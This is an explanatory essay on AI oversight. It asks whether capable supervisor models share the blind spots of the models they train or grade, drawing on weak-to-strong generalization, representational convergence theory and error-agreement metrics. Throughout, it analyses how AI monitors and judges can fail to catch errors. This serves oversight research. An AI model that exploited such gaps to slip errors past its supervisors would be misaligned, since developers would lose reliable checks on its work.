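# Whether stronger AI supervisors must share their students' blind spots

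## The argument and its terms

AI developers use AI models to train, grade and check other AI models. The model that supplies the labels, grades or checks is the supervisor, and the model it trains or judges is the student. A supervisor that makes the same mistakes as its student will approve them. Research since 2024 suggests that capable models may be growing more alike. If so, it is uncertain whether a supervisor can be both strong enough to be useful and different enough from the student to catch its errors.

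Grading is the simplest case. Suppose a student is asked which planet in the solar system is the hottest and answers "Mercury", when the right answer is Venus. A supervisor without an answer key has to judge the reply by what it has learned. If it has learned the fact correctly, it will reject the reply. But it may have learned the same misconception, which is a natural one because Mercury is closest to the Sun. It then accepts the reply, and the developer records a success. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in an experiment that used one model's answers as the key for grading others, so the judge credited a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one. A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model errs without detecting the error. A supervisor shares its student's blind spot when it also fails to detect the student's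 error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that laboratories turn to models for this work partly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect. They use the term "AI oversight" for both scoring a model's outputs and annotating its training data. The saving can be large. In an August 2026 study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI agents devised and ran training methods for roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, according to The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*.

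Another reason, besides cost, is that some outputs are becoming too hard for people to check at all. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

Anthropic uses AI models to test and grade its models before release, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of the method, describes about 2,300 sessions for each model tested, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model probes the target in simulated situations, and a separate judge model scores the target's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions, including honesty. Anthropic used an automated behavioral audit again in its alignment assessment of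 Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

### The weak-to-strong set-up

Much of the research on supervisors and students starts from experiments that Burns and colleagues published at OpenAI in December 2023. They were concerned with human supervisors. Developers steer current models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Raters would often be unable to do this for a model far beyond human ability, which would make them weak supervisors of a strong student.

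Superhuman models were not available for such a test, so Burns and colleagues studied an analogy, with a small language model in the place of the human and a large one in the place of the superhuman system. For each task they took three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct answers, which means that they continued its training on the task in question. This model is the supervisor. It then labeled a fresh set of examples, some of them wrongly.
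2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct answers instead, to estimate the best that it could do. This is the ceiling.

The result is a single number, the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the trained student reaches 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points, which gives a value of 0.5. A value of 0 means that the student scored no better than its supervisor, and a value of 1 means that the supervisor's errors did not lower the student's score.

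Students did better than their supervisors fairly consistently, which is what the term weak-to-strong generalization refers to. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), notes that a student may instead simply learn to imitate all the errors in the labels, which would give a value near 0. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. An extra training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions, even against its supervisor, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that students can outperform their supervisors because a large pretrained model already represents most of what it needs for the task, so the labels only have to draw this knowledge out.

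Researchers still use this set-up. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two human researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a small pair of openly available models and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 0.97. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, so the higher figure may reflect that pair of models more than supervision in general.

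The measure is of limited use for studying blind spots because it compares accuracies, which do not show which items a student gets wrong. Two students can each recover half of the gap, one by avoiding the supervisor's random errors but repeating its systematic ones, and the other by doing the reverse. Burns and colleagues also warn that the errors of today's weak models may differ in type from those of human supervisors. Future models will probably have detailed knowledge of human behavior, which could make human errors easier for them to imitate. The students Burns and colleagues tested were pretrained on a great deal of competent human writing, which may have made their abilities artificially easy to draw out.

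### Premises and conclusion

A natural response to a weak supervisor is to find a stronger one, whose labels contain fewer errors. The argument about shared blind spots is that this remedy brings a problem of its own. It has three premises:

- P1: As models become more capable, their representations converge.
- P2: Models with similar representations make similar mistakes.
- P3: A supervisor is useful only if it is capable.
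- Conclusion: Every useful supervisor shares its student's blind spots.

The parts come from different places. P1 is the thesis of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. A representation is the vector of internal activations, in effect a long list of numbers, by which a network encodes an input. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other, so a direct comparison makes little sense. Huh and colleagues compare the relations between inputs instead. If *f* is the function that turns an input into its vector, the similarity of two inputs within one network is the inner product of their vectors:

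*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) = ⟨*f*(*x*ᵢ), *f*(*x*ⱼ)⟩

A network's kernel is the table of similarities between its representations of every pair of inputs, and representational alignment is how closely two networks' kernels agree. Huh and colleagues find an input's nearest neighbors in each network and calculate the share that the two networks have in common. If both networks place a photograph of a wolf next to dogs and foxes, they are aligned on that input, even if they represent it with different numbers.

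Huh and colleagues argue that alignment between models rises as the models grow and improve, even between text models and image models, and that they are converging on a statistical model of the reality behind the data. They attribute the trend to the need to perform more tasks, greater capacity, and deep networks' bias toward simple solutions. Their paper is about how models encode the world, and later authors connected it to supervision.

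Goel and colleagues cite the finding on representations and ask whether it also leads to more similar mistakes. They found that, across 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar errors. They see this as a danger for oversight because developers will rely more on AI supervisors as the remaining errors become harder for people to find. Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models make similar errors. They say that work on the similarity of internal representations suggests a mechanistic explanation for their results, so they offer P2 as a possibility. Both groups measured answers, while Huh and colleagues measured activations, and the fact that both kinds of similarity rise together does not show that one causes the other. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

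P3 seems like common sense, and the grading case supports it. A judge that works from its own answers cannot credit a student for getting right what the judge gets wrong, and Kim and colleagues found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. The problem is greatest for the most capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable frontier model to date. When the student is its company's most capable model, any other model from that company is a weaker judge, and a second copy of the student has had the same training and presumably has the same blind spots.

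Even so, "useful" is a matter of degree. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, supervisors improved students far stronger than themselves. Goel and colleagues also note that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where a solution is easier to check than to produce. P3 is therefore more plausible for a judge that has to answer hard questions unaided than for supervisors in general.

The argument also makes two assumptions that its premises don't state. The first is that the student, like the supervisor, is capable. P1 covers only pairs of capable models, so it doesn't apply when a small model supervises a large one. The second is that a supervisor will miss a mistake it would have made itself. A supervisor that would have answered "Mercury" may still catch the error if the student sets out its reasoning, or if the supervisor can look the fact up. Similar mistakes become shared blind spots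 only to the extent that the supervisor relies on the same knowledge to judge an answer as it would to produce one.

### What "similar", "must" and "blind spots" can mean

People who discuss the argument can easily misunderstand one another, because models can be similar in their representations, their outputs or their errors. Functional similarity is the degree to which two models give the same outputs, whatever happens inside them. Models with similar representations can still give different outputs, since their later layers can use the same encoding differently. Functional similarity also doesn't require similar representations. Goel and colleagues observe that models with very different architectures can still produce fairly similar outputs.

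Similar outputs are in turn weak evidence of similar errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of items even if their errors are unrelated, so most of their agreement comes from accuracy, which is no cause for worry. Studies of shared blind spots therefore have to look at the errors themselves, and to distinguish failing on the same items from giving the same wrong answer. This distinction matters a good deal when the supervisor judges the student's answers, and less when it writes training labels. Suppose the student answers that the hottest planet is Mercury, and its supervisor would answer Mars. Both are wrong, since the hottest planet is Venus, but the supervisor will still reject "Mercury", and the grade will be right by luck. If the same supervisor writes training labels, "Mars" does as much harm as any other wrong label.

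The word "must" makes the claim easy to refute, since one capable pair with different blind spots would be enough. A rising trend in similarity supports the weaker claim that capable supervisors tend to share their students' errors. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for convergence, but it holds strictly only in an idealized world where every kind of observation, whether a picture or a sentence, preserves all the information about the underlying event. In their measurements, the alignment between language and vision models rose with capability, but only to 0.16 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and they leave open whether the remaining distance is noise or real difference. A tendency to share errors can still be serious for a developer, depending on how many of the student's errors the supervisor lets through.

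The conclusion also depends on how many blind spots the supervisor and student share. If they shared all of them, the supervisor's check would find nothing that the student could not have found alone. If they share only some, the check still has value, and what matters is which errors remain and how much harm they do. Convergence might even reduce the total number of errors. Huh and colleagues suggest that models which approach an accurate picture of reality should hallucinate (assert falsehoods) less as they grow, provided that their training data are sufficiently complete and diverse. They expect the remaining biases to reflect those of the data more closely. On that view, strong models would make fewer mistakes but would tend to share those found in their data.

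Three objections to the argument recur. First, models may keep residual features, meaning internal features of one model that have no counterpart in another, and a supervisor could use these to catch what its student misses. Second, models trained on different kinds of data, such as images instead of text, or with different objectives may not converge in the respects that matter. Huh and colleagues accept that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot arrive at the same representation. Third, models may converge only in well-sampled regions, meaning the kinds of input that have many examples in the training data, and still differ on rare and unfamiliar inputs.

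## Theory: why capable networks might come to represent the world alike

P1, the premise that representations converge as models become more capable, needs an explanation. If networks resemble one another only because developers use the same few designs and datasets, the resemblance could fade when those change. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes a deeper reason, which is that different networks learn from data produced by the same world. Huh and colleagues named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the objects outside the cave.

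The hypothesis claims that all competent networks represent the world in the same way, and that this common representation is an accurate statistical model of reality. Earlier researchers called the first claim the Anna Karenina scenario, after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. The first claim could be true without the second if competent networks all arrived at the same distorted picture, in which case a competent supervisor would share the distortions of a competent student.

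### Three proposed causes

The three causes that Huh and colleagues propose can act together. One is the number of tasks a network has to perform. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can rely on ear shape, fur texture or even the usual background. If it also has to estimate each animal's size and describe what the animal is doing, fewer encodings will work. Every additional task or training example rules out some solutions, so two networks that meet many demands should have less room to differ.

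Cao and Yamins had described this idea in 2024 as the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller the set of solutions. Their version was informal, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since turned it into theorems. They measure a task's difficulty by the number of units in a layer that any network of a given design must use to solve it. Suppose that a linear map (plus a constant shift) converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers. Then the share of units in the earlier layer that have an individual counterpart in the other network is at least:

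units that the task requires / units in the layer

If the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80% of them have a counterpart. In a layer of 10,000 units, the same task would guarantee counterparts for less than 1%. A second group of theorems shows that when two networks of minimal size agree at the last layer, they also agree at the earlier ones. These guarantees are strong for networks with little spare capacity, but they don't show that enlarging a network makes it more like others unless its tasks also become harder. The argument from tasks also assumes that both networks have the same tasks and succeed at them. Even then, a smaller set of solutions may still contain several that differ a good deal.

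Capacity is the next proposed cause. Small networks may be unable to represent the best solution, so two of them can learn different approximations to it. Large networks are more likely to be able to represent it, and if two of them learn it, their representations will be alike. This assumes that a single representation is best for both networks' training objectives and that there is enough data to identify it. Training also has to find it, which greater size doesn't ensure.

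Two large networks that give the same answers on their training data could still encode that data differently. Huh and colleagues expect a bias toward simple fits, stronger in larger networks, to reduce such differences. This bias would make networks with different designs converge only if the same fits are simple for all of them. The result would be an accurate model of the world only if the simple fit is also the true one. To support this last condition, Huh and colleagues appeal to the view that the fundamental laws of nature are simple, which gives less reason to expect simple fits to be accurate in subjects like history or tax law.

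They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation. Researchers often aim for systems that reason as people do and favor designs that run well on available hardware. Both habits could make models more alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

### The derivation for contrastive learners

Huh and colleagues also derive what the common representation would be in an idealized case of contrastive learning, in which a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs.

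Imagine a world with only four events: snow, a sledge, a palm tree and a beach. A camera turns each event into its own picture, and a writer turns each into its own word. The events follow one another in time, and two events co-occur if they fall within a short window. Suppose that 64 co-occurring pairs divide up like this:

| | Snow | Sledge | Palm tree | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
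| Sledge | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Palm tree | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Beach | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Each event makes up a quarter of the total, so if the events were unrelated, every cell would hold 4 pairs. The co-occurrence probability of snow and sledge, *P*(snow, sledge), is 6/64.

The image network receives two pictures and has to judge whether they form a genuine pair or a random one. If half of its training pairs are genuine, the odds that a picture of snow and a picture of a sledge belong together are their co-occurrence probability divided by the probability of drawing them separately, (6/64) / (1/4 × 1/4), or 1.5. For snow and a palm tree the odds are only 0.25. The network expresses its judgment through the inner product of the two vectors, which training pushes toward the logarithm of these odds. At the optimum, for any two observations *a* and *b*:

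⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + *c*

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than by chance, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if they tend to occur apart. The constant *c* depends on the share of genuine pairs in training. In base 2, the pointwise mutual information is 1 for an event with itself, about 0.58 for snow and sledge, and −2 for snow and palm tree.

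If about 60% of the training pairs are genuine, *c* is about 0.6, and these vectors give the required inner products, apart from rounding:

- snow: (1.18, 0.46, 0)
- sledge: (1.18, −0.46, 0)
- palm tree: (−1.18, 0, 0.46)
- beach: (−1.18, 0, −0.46)

The first number separates winter from the seaside, and the other two distinguish the events within each group. The network learned this grouping without season labels, because the grouping affects which events occur together.

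A second network is trained only on the writer's words. Each event has exactly one word and each word stands for exactly one event, so the words co-occur exactly as often as the pictures do. The text network therefore learns from the same table, and its best inner products are the same, up to its own constant. Its vectors may be a rotated version of the image network's, but rotation doesn't change inner products. Both networks reach the same kernel, although neither was trained on the other's data.

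Huh and colleagues tried this with colors. They calculated pointwise mutual information for colors from nearby pixels in photographs, and separately took representations of 20 color words from language models. Both gave roughly the arrangement that people perceive, with similar colors near one another. Huh and colleagues present the kernel as one candidate for what models converge on, but there is still no consensus on what that is, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026).

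### Where the derivation stops

The requirement that observations lose no information matters even in this small world. Suppose the writer has only one word, "winter", for both snow and sledge. The text network can still separate winter from the seaside as the image network does, because "winter" and "palm tree" co-occur at a quarter of the chance rate. But it has one vector for snow and sledge where the image network has two, and no amount of training on these words will enable it to distinguish them.

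Images and text don't carry all the same information. Huh and colleagues note that words can't fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They therefore propose a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which two representations align only up to a cap set by the information their inputs share and the capacity of each model. They leave open whether the cap matters in practice, though they found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models. *Can multimodal representation learning by alignment preserve modality-specific information?* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that deliberately training two modalities to align sacrifices information found in only one of them.

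A second requirement is enough data and training for the inner products to reach their target. Real networks must estimate co-occurrence from a limited sample, which is hardest for rare events. Vectors with those inner products must also exist. Huh and colleagues prove that they do if the world is smooth enough, a condition they call somewhat strict. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The four-event world violates it, because snow and sledge co-occur more often than chance, but still has exact vectors.

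Even if all this holds, the kernel records only how pairs of events occur together. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is lit, so if the three are separate events, every pair has a pointwise mutual information of zero, and the kernel doesn't capture the rule that connects them. Many questions that a supervisor has to judge, such as whether a proof is valid, depend on relations among many elements. A model also has to turn its representation into an answer, and the derivation doesn't cover that step. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on reasoning problems and found that their representations were much more alike before the models reached a decision than after.

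The training objective also matters. Huh and colleagues' proof covers contrastive learning, but language models mostly learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The paper cites related results for predictive training but doesn't include it in the proof. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove for a small model that even learners with different contrastive objectives agree only on the order of the distances between inputs, not on the distances themselves. Two such learners would both place the sledge nearer to snow than to the palm tree, but disagree about how much nearer.

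Huh and colleagues also make an exception for special-purpose systems. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and either may do best with a shortcut that doesn't rely on a general picture of reality. A supervisor trained only to detect one kind of flaw would at least partly fall under this exception.

### Later proofs and their conditions

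Several researchers have since tried to prove convergence for other kinds of training. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) about deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix. Fixed matrices before and after these layers stand in for the rest of a larger model. After two such networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small random batch of examples, every layer of one has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scale. This holds even if the networks differ in depth and width, and even if one receives a reversible linear transformation of the other's data.

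This is surprising because most of the best solutions are not aligned. For example, a network with two weights that must multiply to 6 could use 2 and 3, or 1 and 6. The output would be the same, but the value passed between the layers would differ. Training in random batches acts like a slight penalty on steep gradients, which favors one particular way of splitting the product between layers. Ziyin and Chuang point out that this cause is different from those Huh and colleagues proposed. The competing solutions all compute the same function, so they don't differ in capacity or simplicity.

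They also list six things that break the result:

- weight decay, a common technique that penalizes large weights
- training in infinitely small steps, which removes the effect of random batches
- different transformations of the target outputs
- training that stops at an inferior solution
- features in one network's data that the other's data lack
- aligned solutions so sensitive to small changes in the weights that training can't settle on them

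Weight decay is the awkward item because Huh and colleagues mention it as one possible source of the simplicity bias that should make networks represent the world alike. The proof also requires the error that remains after training to be random noise, unrelated to the input. A blind spot is an error tied to a certain kind of input, so the theorem guarantees perfect alignment only for networks without blind spots.

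*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) contains a proof that comes closer to models in use. Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) learn to give similar vectors to two inputs treated as views of the same thing, while another term in the objective keeps all the vectors from becoming identical. The paper proves that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation, up to rotation, if their training pairs link the same states of the world. This is because, as in the four-event world, each model solves the same problem in different coordinates. The theorem assumes a finite world, observations that each identify the state behind them, perfect training, and an optimum that is unique apart from rotation. If the pairs differ between modalities, the representations can also differ, but only by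 an amount limited by how much the pairs differ. This limit keeps patterns that stand out clearly in the data aligned, but the weakest patterns that a model encodes may not align at all.

How far networks converge depends heavily on what their training treats as a pair. Captions that two people write for the same photograph share the scene, while two fragments of a single caption also share its wording. A model trained on fragments may therefore devote part of its representation to wording, which no image model can match. Balestriero and LeCun show that next-token prediction resembles training on fragments, since it pairs the start of a document with its continuation. They suggest that this is why language models align only partly with vision models. When one language model supervises another, however, both have usually learned from the same documents. They have the same wording to encode,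 so by the same reasoning they could converge on patterns in the text as well as on the world it describes.

Other work starts from the outputs and asks when similar outputs imply similar representations. This belongs to identifiability theory, the study of how far a model's outputs determine its internals. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that have a vector *f*(*x*) for each input and a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible output, and that calculate probabilities from their inner product:

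*P*(*y* | *x*) ∝ exp ⟨*f*(*x*), *g*(*y*)⟩

Language models that predict the next token have this form. Earlier researchers had proved that if two such models give identical probabilities for every input and output, and their vectors vary in every direction of the space, then an invertible linear map connects their representations.

Real models are never identical, and Nielsen and colleagues show that the result can fail when two models differ only slightly. They measured the difference between two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure that is zero when the probabilities match. In pairs of models they constructed, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the correlation between the representations stayed close to zero. The divergence gives little weight to outputs that both models give very low probability, but those outputs also help determine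 the vectors' positions. The researchers found a similar mismatch in two image classifiers they trained in the same way. The classifiers performed almost equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other between cars and horses.

Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance that also accounts for unlikely outputs, and prove that models close by this measure do have similar representations. The guarantee weakens as the vectors get longer. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, it applies only if the distance is below about 0.0001, and even their small image classifiers were too far apart for it to apply. In tests on artificial data, wider networks did become more alike, which fits the capacity argument. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists further proofs that representations converge at the global optimum of several training objectives,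 provided the data come from a suitable process. The results of Nielsen and colleagues suggest caution about applying such proofs to real networks, which only come near the optimum. The identifiability results also infer similar representations from similar outputs, whereas P2 needs an inference from representations to errors.

### Converging on the truth and converging on an error

If the hypothesis held in its ideal form, it would undermine the argument about shared blind spots. A supervisor and a student that both had a true model of the world, and could use it without fault, would err only where the world itself is unpredictable, so they would have no blind spots to share. P2 matters only if something other than converging on the truth makes their remaining errors alike.

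A little algebra shows the difference. Let *T* be the true representation, and rotate the supervisor's representation *S* and the student's representation *U* into the same coordinates. Each is the truth plus an error:

*S* = *T* + *e*ₛ and *U* = *T* + *e*ᵤ, so *S* − *U* = *e*ₛ − *e*ᵤ

The two representations can become more similar because both errors shrink or because the errors grow more alike. In the first case, the supervisor improves and may still catch what the student misses, since the small errors that remain can point in different directions. In the second case, its checks become less useful. A measure of alignment compares only *S* with *U*, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases.

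Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion using a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about mental states. If a state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state represents dogs, with occasional mistakes, or dogs and badly lit horses. Two networks that both confuse the horse with a dog would look perfectly aligned on that input. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment can show that models organize information in similar ways, but not that the information is correct.

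The two kinds of convergence lead to different predictions. If models are converging on reality, they should be most alike where they represent it correctly. *Convergence Without Understanding* tests this prediction and reports a result that conflicts with it. This is evidence against the simplest reading of the hypothesis, although solving a reasoning problem takes more than an accurate representation of the world.

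One source of shared error is a gap in the data. Suppose that people in the four-event world also ride sledges down sand dunes by the sea, but nobody writes about it. Every network trained on text will learn that sledges and beaches rarely go together. The proofs of convergence still apply, because they concern the statistics of the training data, even where those differ from the world. Greater capacity would only help the networks learn the wrong frequency more precisely. False statements that many writers repeat, such as the claim that Mercury is the hottest planet, would have the same effect.

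Networks may also share blind spots because they learn the same shortcuts. If every sledge in the training pictures stands on snow, a network can recognize sledges by the white background. That rule fits the data and may be simpler than learning the shape. Two networks with the same bias toward simplicity could both adopt it and both fail to recognize a sledge on grass. Two of the causes that Huh and colleagues propose have opposite effects on shortcuts. More varied tasks should eliminate this one, since some of them will require the shape. But the simplicity bias favors whichever shortcuts are left, and the more uniformly it acts across networks, the more likely a supervisor and student are to share them.

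A developer could deal with a gap in the data by choosing a supervisor trained on other sources, such as photographs of the dunes. Shared shortcuts may be harder to avoid, because a supervisor trained on entirely different pictures could still learn the white-background rule if the sledges in them also stood on snow.

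## Theory: what shared errors cost a supervisor

The damage from shared mistakes depends on what fraction of the student's errors the supervisor would also make. Raw agreement between the two is a poor measure of that fraction, because much of the agreement comes from both being right.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers devised error consistency in 2020 to compare the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. As Goel and colleagues explain, it measures how far two models' errors overlap beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

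*k* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if their errors were unrelated, which is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) for models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂. When *k* is 0, the errors overlap no more than they would by chance. When *k* is 1, the models fail on exactly the same items, and when *k* is negative, they tend to fail on different ones.

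Suppose that a student is wrong on 40% of questions, its supervisor is wrong on 45%, and *k* is 0.3. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45, or 0.51, so observed agreement is 0.51 + 0.3 × 0.49, or about 0.66. If *s* is the supervisor's error rate and *t* the student's, rearranging the definition gives the error overlap:

share of items that both get wrong = *st* + *k*(*s* + *t* − 2*st*) / 2

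Here, the student and supervisor are both wrong on 25% of all questions. The student is wrong on 40%, so the supervisor is wrong on 63% of the student's errors. The table compares this pair with two pairs that are more accurate.

| Student's error rate | Supervisor's error rate | *k* | Both wrong | Share of the student's errors that the supervisor also gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 0.3 | 25% | 63% |
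| 10% | 12% | 0.6 | 7% | 71% |
| 10% | 12% | 0.3 | 4% | 41% |

If models become more accurate while *k* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, shared errors become much rarer, but the supervisor is wrong on a larger share of the student's remaining errors. If *k* stayed at 0.3, the gain in accuracy would instead reduce that share to 41%. At these error rates, the share grows only if *k* rises above about 0.52. The argument about shared blind spots therefore requires *k* to rise steeply enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy.

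If the student and supervisor have the same error rate *e*, the supervisor would also make a share *e* + *k*(1 − *e*) of the student's errors. When *e* is small, this share is close to *k*.

A developer without an answer key might mistake a rise in *k* for progress, because the supervisor objects less often. In the pairs with error rates of 10% and 12%, one model is right and the other wrong on 14% of questions when *k* is 0.3, but on only 8% when *k* is 0.6. At the higher *k*, the supervisor rejects fewer right answers but also accepts more wrong ones.

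### When both are wrong in different ways

The shares in the table are upper limits on what goes unnoticed when a supervisor compares the student's answer with its own. If both are wrong but the supervisor's answer is "Mars" and the student's is "Mercury", the supervisor will still reject the student's answer. Error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement. It also uses only each model's top answer, not the model's confidence in it.

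Goel and colleagues therefore developed CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). It has the same form as *k*, but they redefine both kinds of agreement. For multiple-choice questions:

- observed agreement = the average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)
- chance agreement = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × the average of 1/(*m* − 1)

Here *p*₁(*o*) is the probability the first model gives option *o*, and the sum runs over the question's options. The result is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. *p̄*₁ is the average probability the first model gives the correct option, and *m* is the number of options. The chance term assumes that unrelated models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options.

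CAPA can differ greatly from *k*. Suppose the student and supervisor with error rates of 40% and 45% answer questions with four options each, and both are always certain of their answers. They are both wrong on 25% of questions, and *k* is 0.3 whether or not their wrong answers match. If those answers always match, CAPA is 0.44. If they match a third of the time, as random picks among three wrong options would, it is 0.16, and if they never match, it is 0.02. With two options per question, two wrong answers are always the same, so CAPA equals *k* for models that are always certain.

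Probabilities matter most in near ties. In an example from Goel and colleagues, one model gives two options probabilities of 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. *k* treats the models as opposites because their top answers differ, even though their probabilities are almost the same. CAPA avoids this, but it can understate the similarity of unconfident models. Two copies of a model that gives 50% to each of two options would pick the same one only half the time. That is no more than chance, so their CAPA is 0 even though they are identical. Two copies that are 99% confident, and right 99% of the time, score 0.49. Part of any rise in CAPA may therefore reflect greater confidence instead of greater similarity. Goel and colleagues report consistent trends with other measures, which makes this a less likely explanation for their main result.

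The assumption about wrong options also affects what a high score means. "Mercury" is a more tempting answer than "Neptune", so two models may both choose it without being alike in any other way. A developer who wants to know what a supervisor will miss is right to count this as similarity, because the supervisor will approve the mistake whatever the reason. But the shared answer is weak evidence for P2, the premise that models make similar mistakes because their representations are similar.

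### What a stronger supervisor cannot miss

However alike two models are, arithmetic limits how many errors they can share. Suppose that the student gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the supervisor gets 60 of the same questions wrong. Even if all 60 of the supervisor's errors fall among the student's 100, the supervisor is right on the other 40. In general, the errors that both make can't cover more than a share *s* of all questions. If *s* is below *t*, the supervisor must therefore be right on at least this share of the student's errors:

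(*t* − *s*) / *t* = 1 − *s*/*t*

A supervisor with half its student's error rate is right on at least half of the student's errors, even if the two represent every input identically. This minimum share depends only on the ratio of the error rates, so it is 40% for a supervisor and student with error rates of 0.6% and 1%, and also for a pair with 6% and 10%. The strongest reading of the conclusion, that a useful supervisor must share all its student's blind spots, is therefore false whenever the supervisor is more accurate than the student.

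A supervisor weaker than its student isn't guaranteed to be right on any of the questions the student gets wrong. If the student is wrong on 10% of questions and the supervisor on 12%, the supervisor could be wrong on all of the questions the student misses, or on none of them. Two models must share errors only if their error rates add up to more than 100%. Whether a particular pair shares errors therefore has to be measured.

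The guarantee applies only to inputs on which the supervisor is more accurate than the student. A supervisor with half its student's overall error rate might still be less accurate on questions about tax law, and it could miss all of the student's errors there. The guarantee also concerns the answers the supervisor would give on its own, so it helps only if the supervisor acts on those answers and isn't swayed by the student's reasoning. Developers can't use the guarantee for their most capable model, because they have no stronger model to supervise it.

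### Why separately built systems fail together

A developer might hope to keep *k* low by taking a supervisor from another company. Engineers have tried something similar for safety-critical software with N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs to the same specification and the system follows the majority of their outputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and reports that people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. With three versions, the system gives the right output as long as any two of them do, so it will fail very rarely if the versions' faults are independent.

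Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams are not enough. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let *θ*(*x*) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. If a developer picks two versions independently at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs:

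mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The squared mean is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were unrelated. The variance is zero if practically every input is equally difficult, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, two independently written programs will fail together more often than that rate, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

The same holds for models if *θ*(*x*) is the share of capable models that err on question *x*. Suppose that *θ* is 0.5 on 10% of questions and 0.01 on the rest. The average model then errs on 5.9% of questions. If errors were independent, two models would both err on 0.35% of questions. They actually both err on 2.5%, about seven times as many. A supervisor from this population also gets wrong 43% of the questions its student gets wrong, and *k* is 0.39, although the two models have no more in common than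 any other two. People who sit the same exam also tend to miss the same hard questions. A positive *k* therefore does not prove that two models work in the same way.

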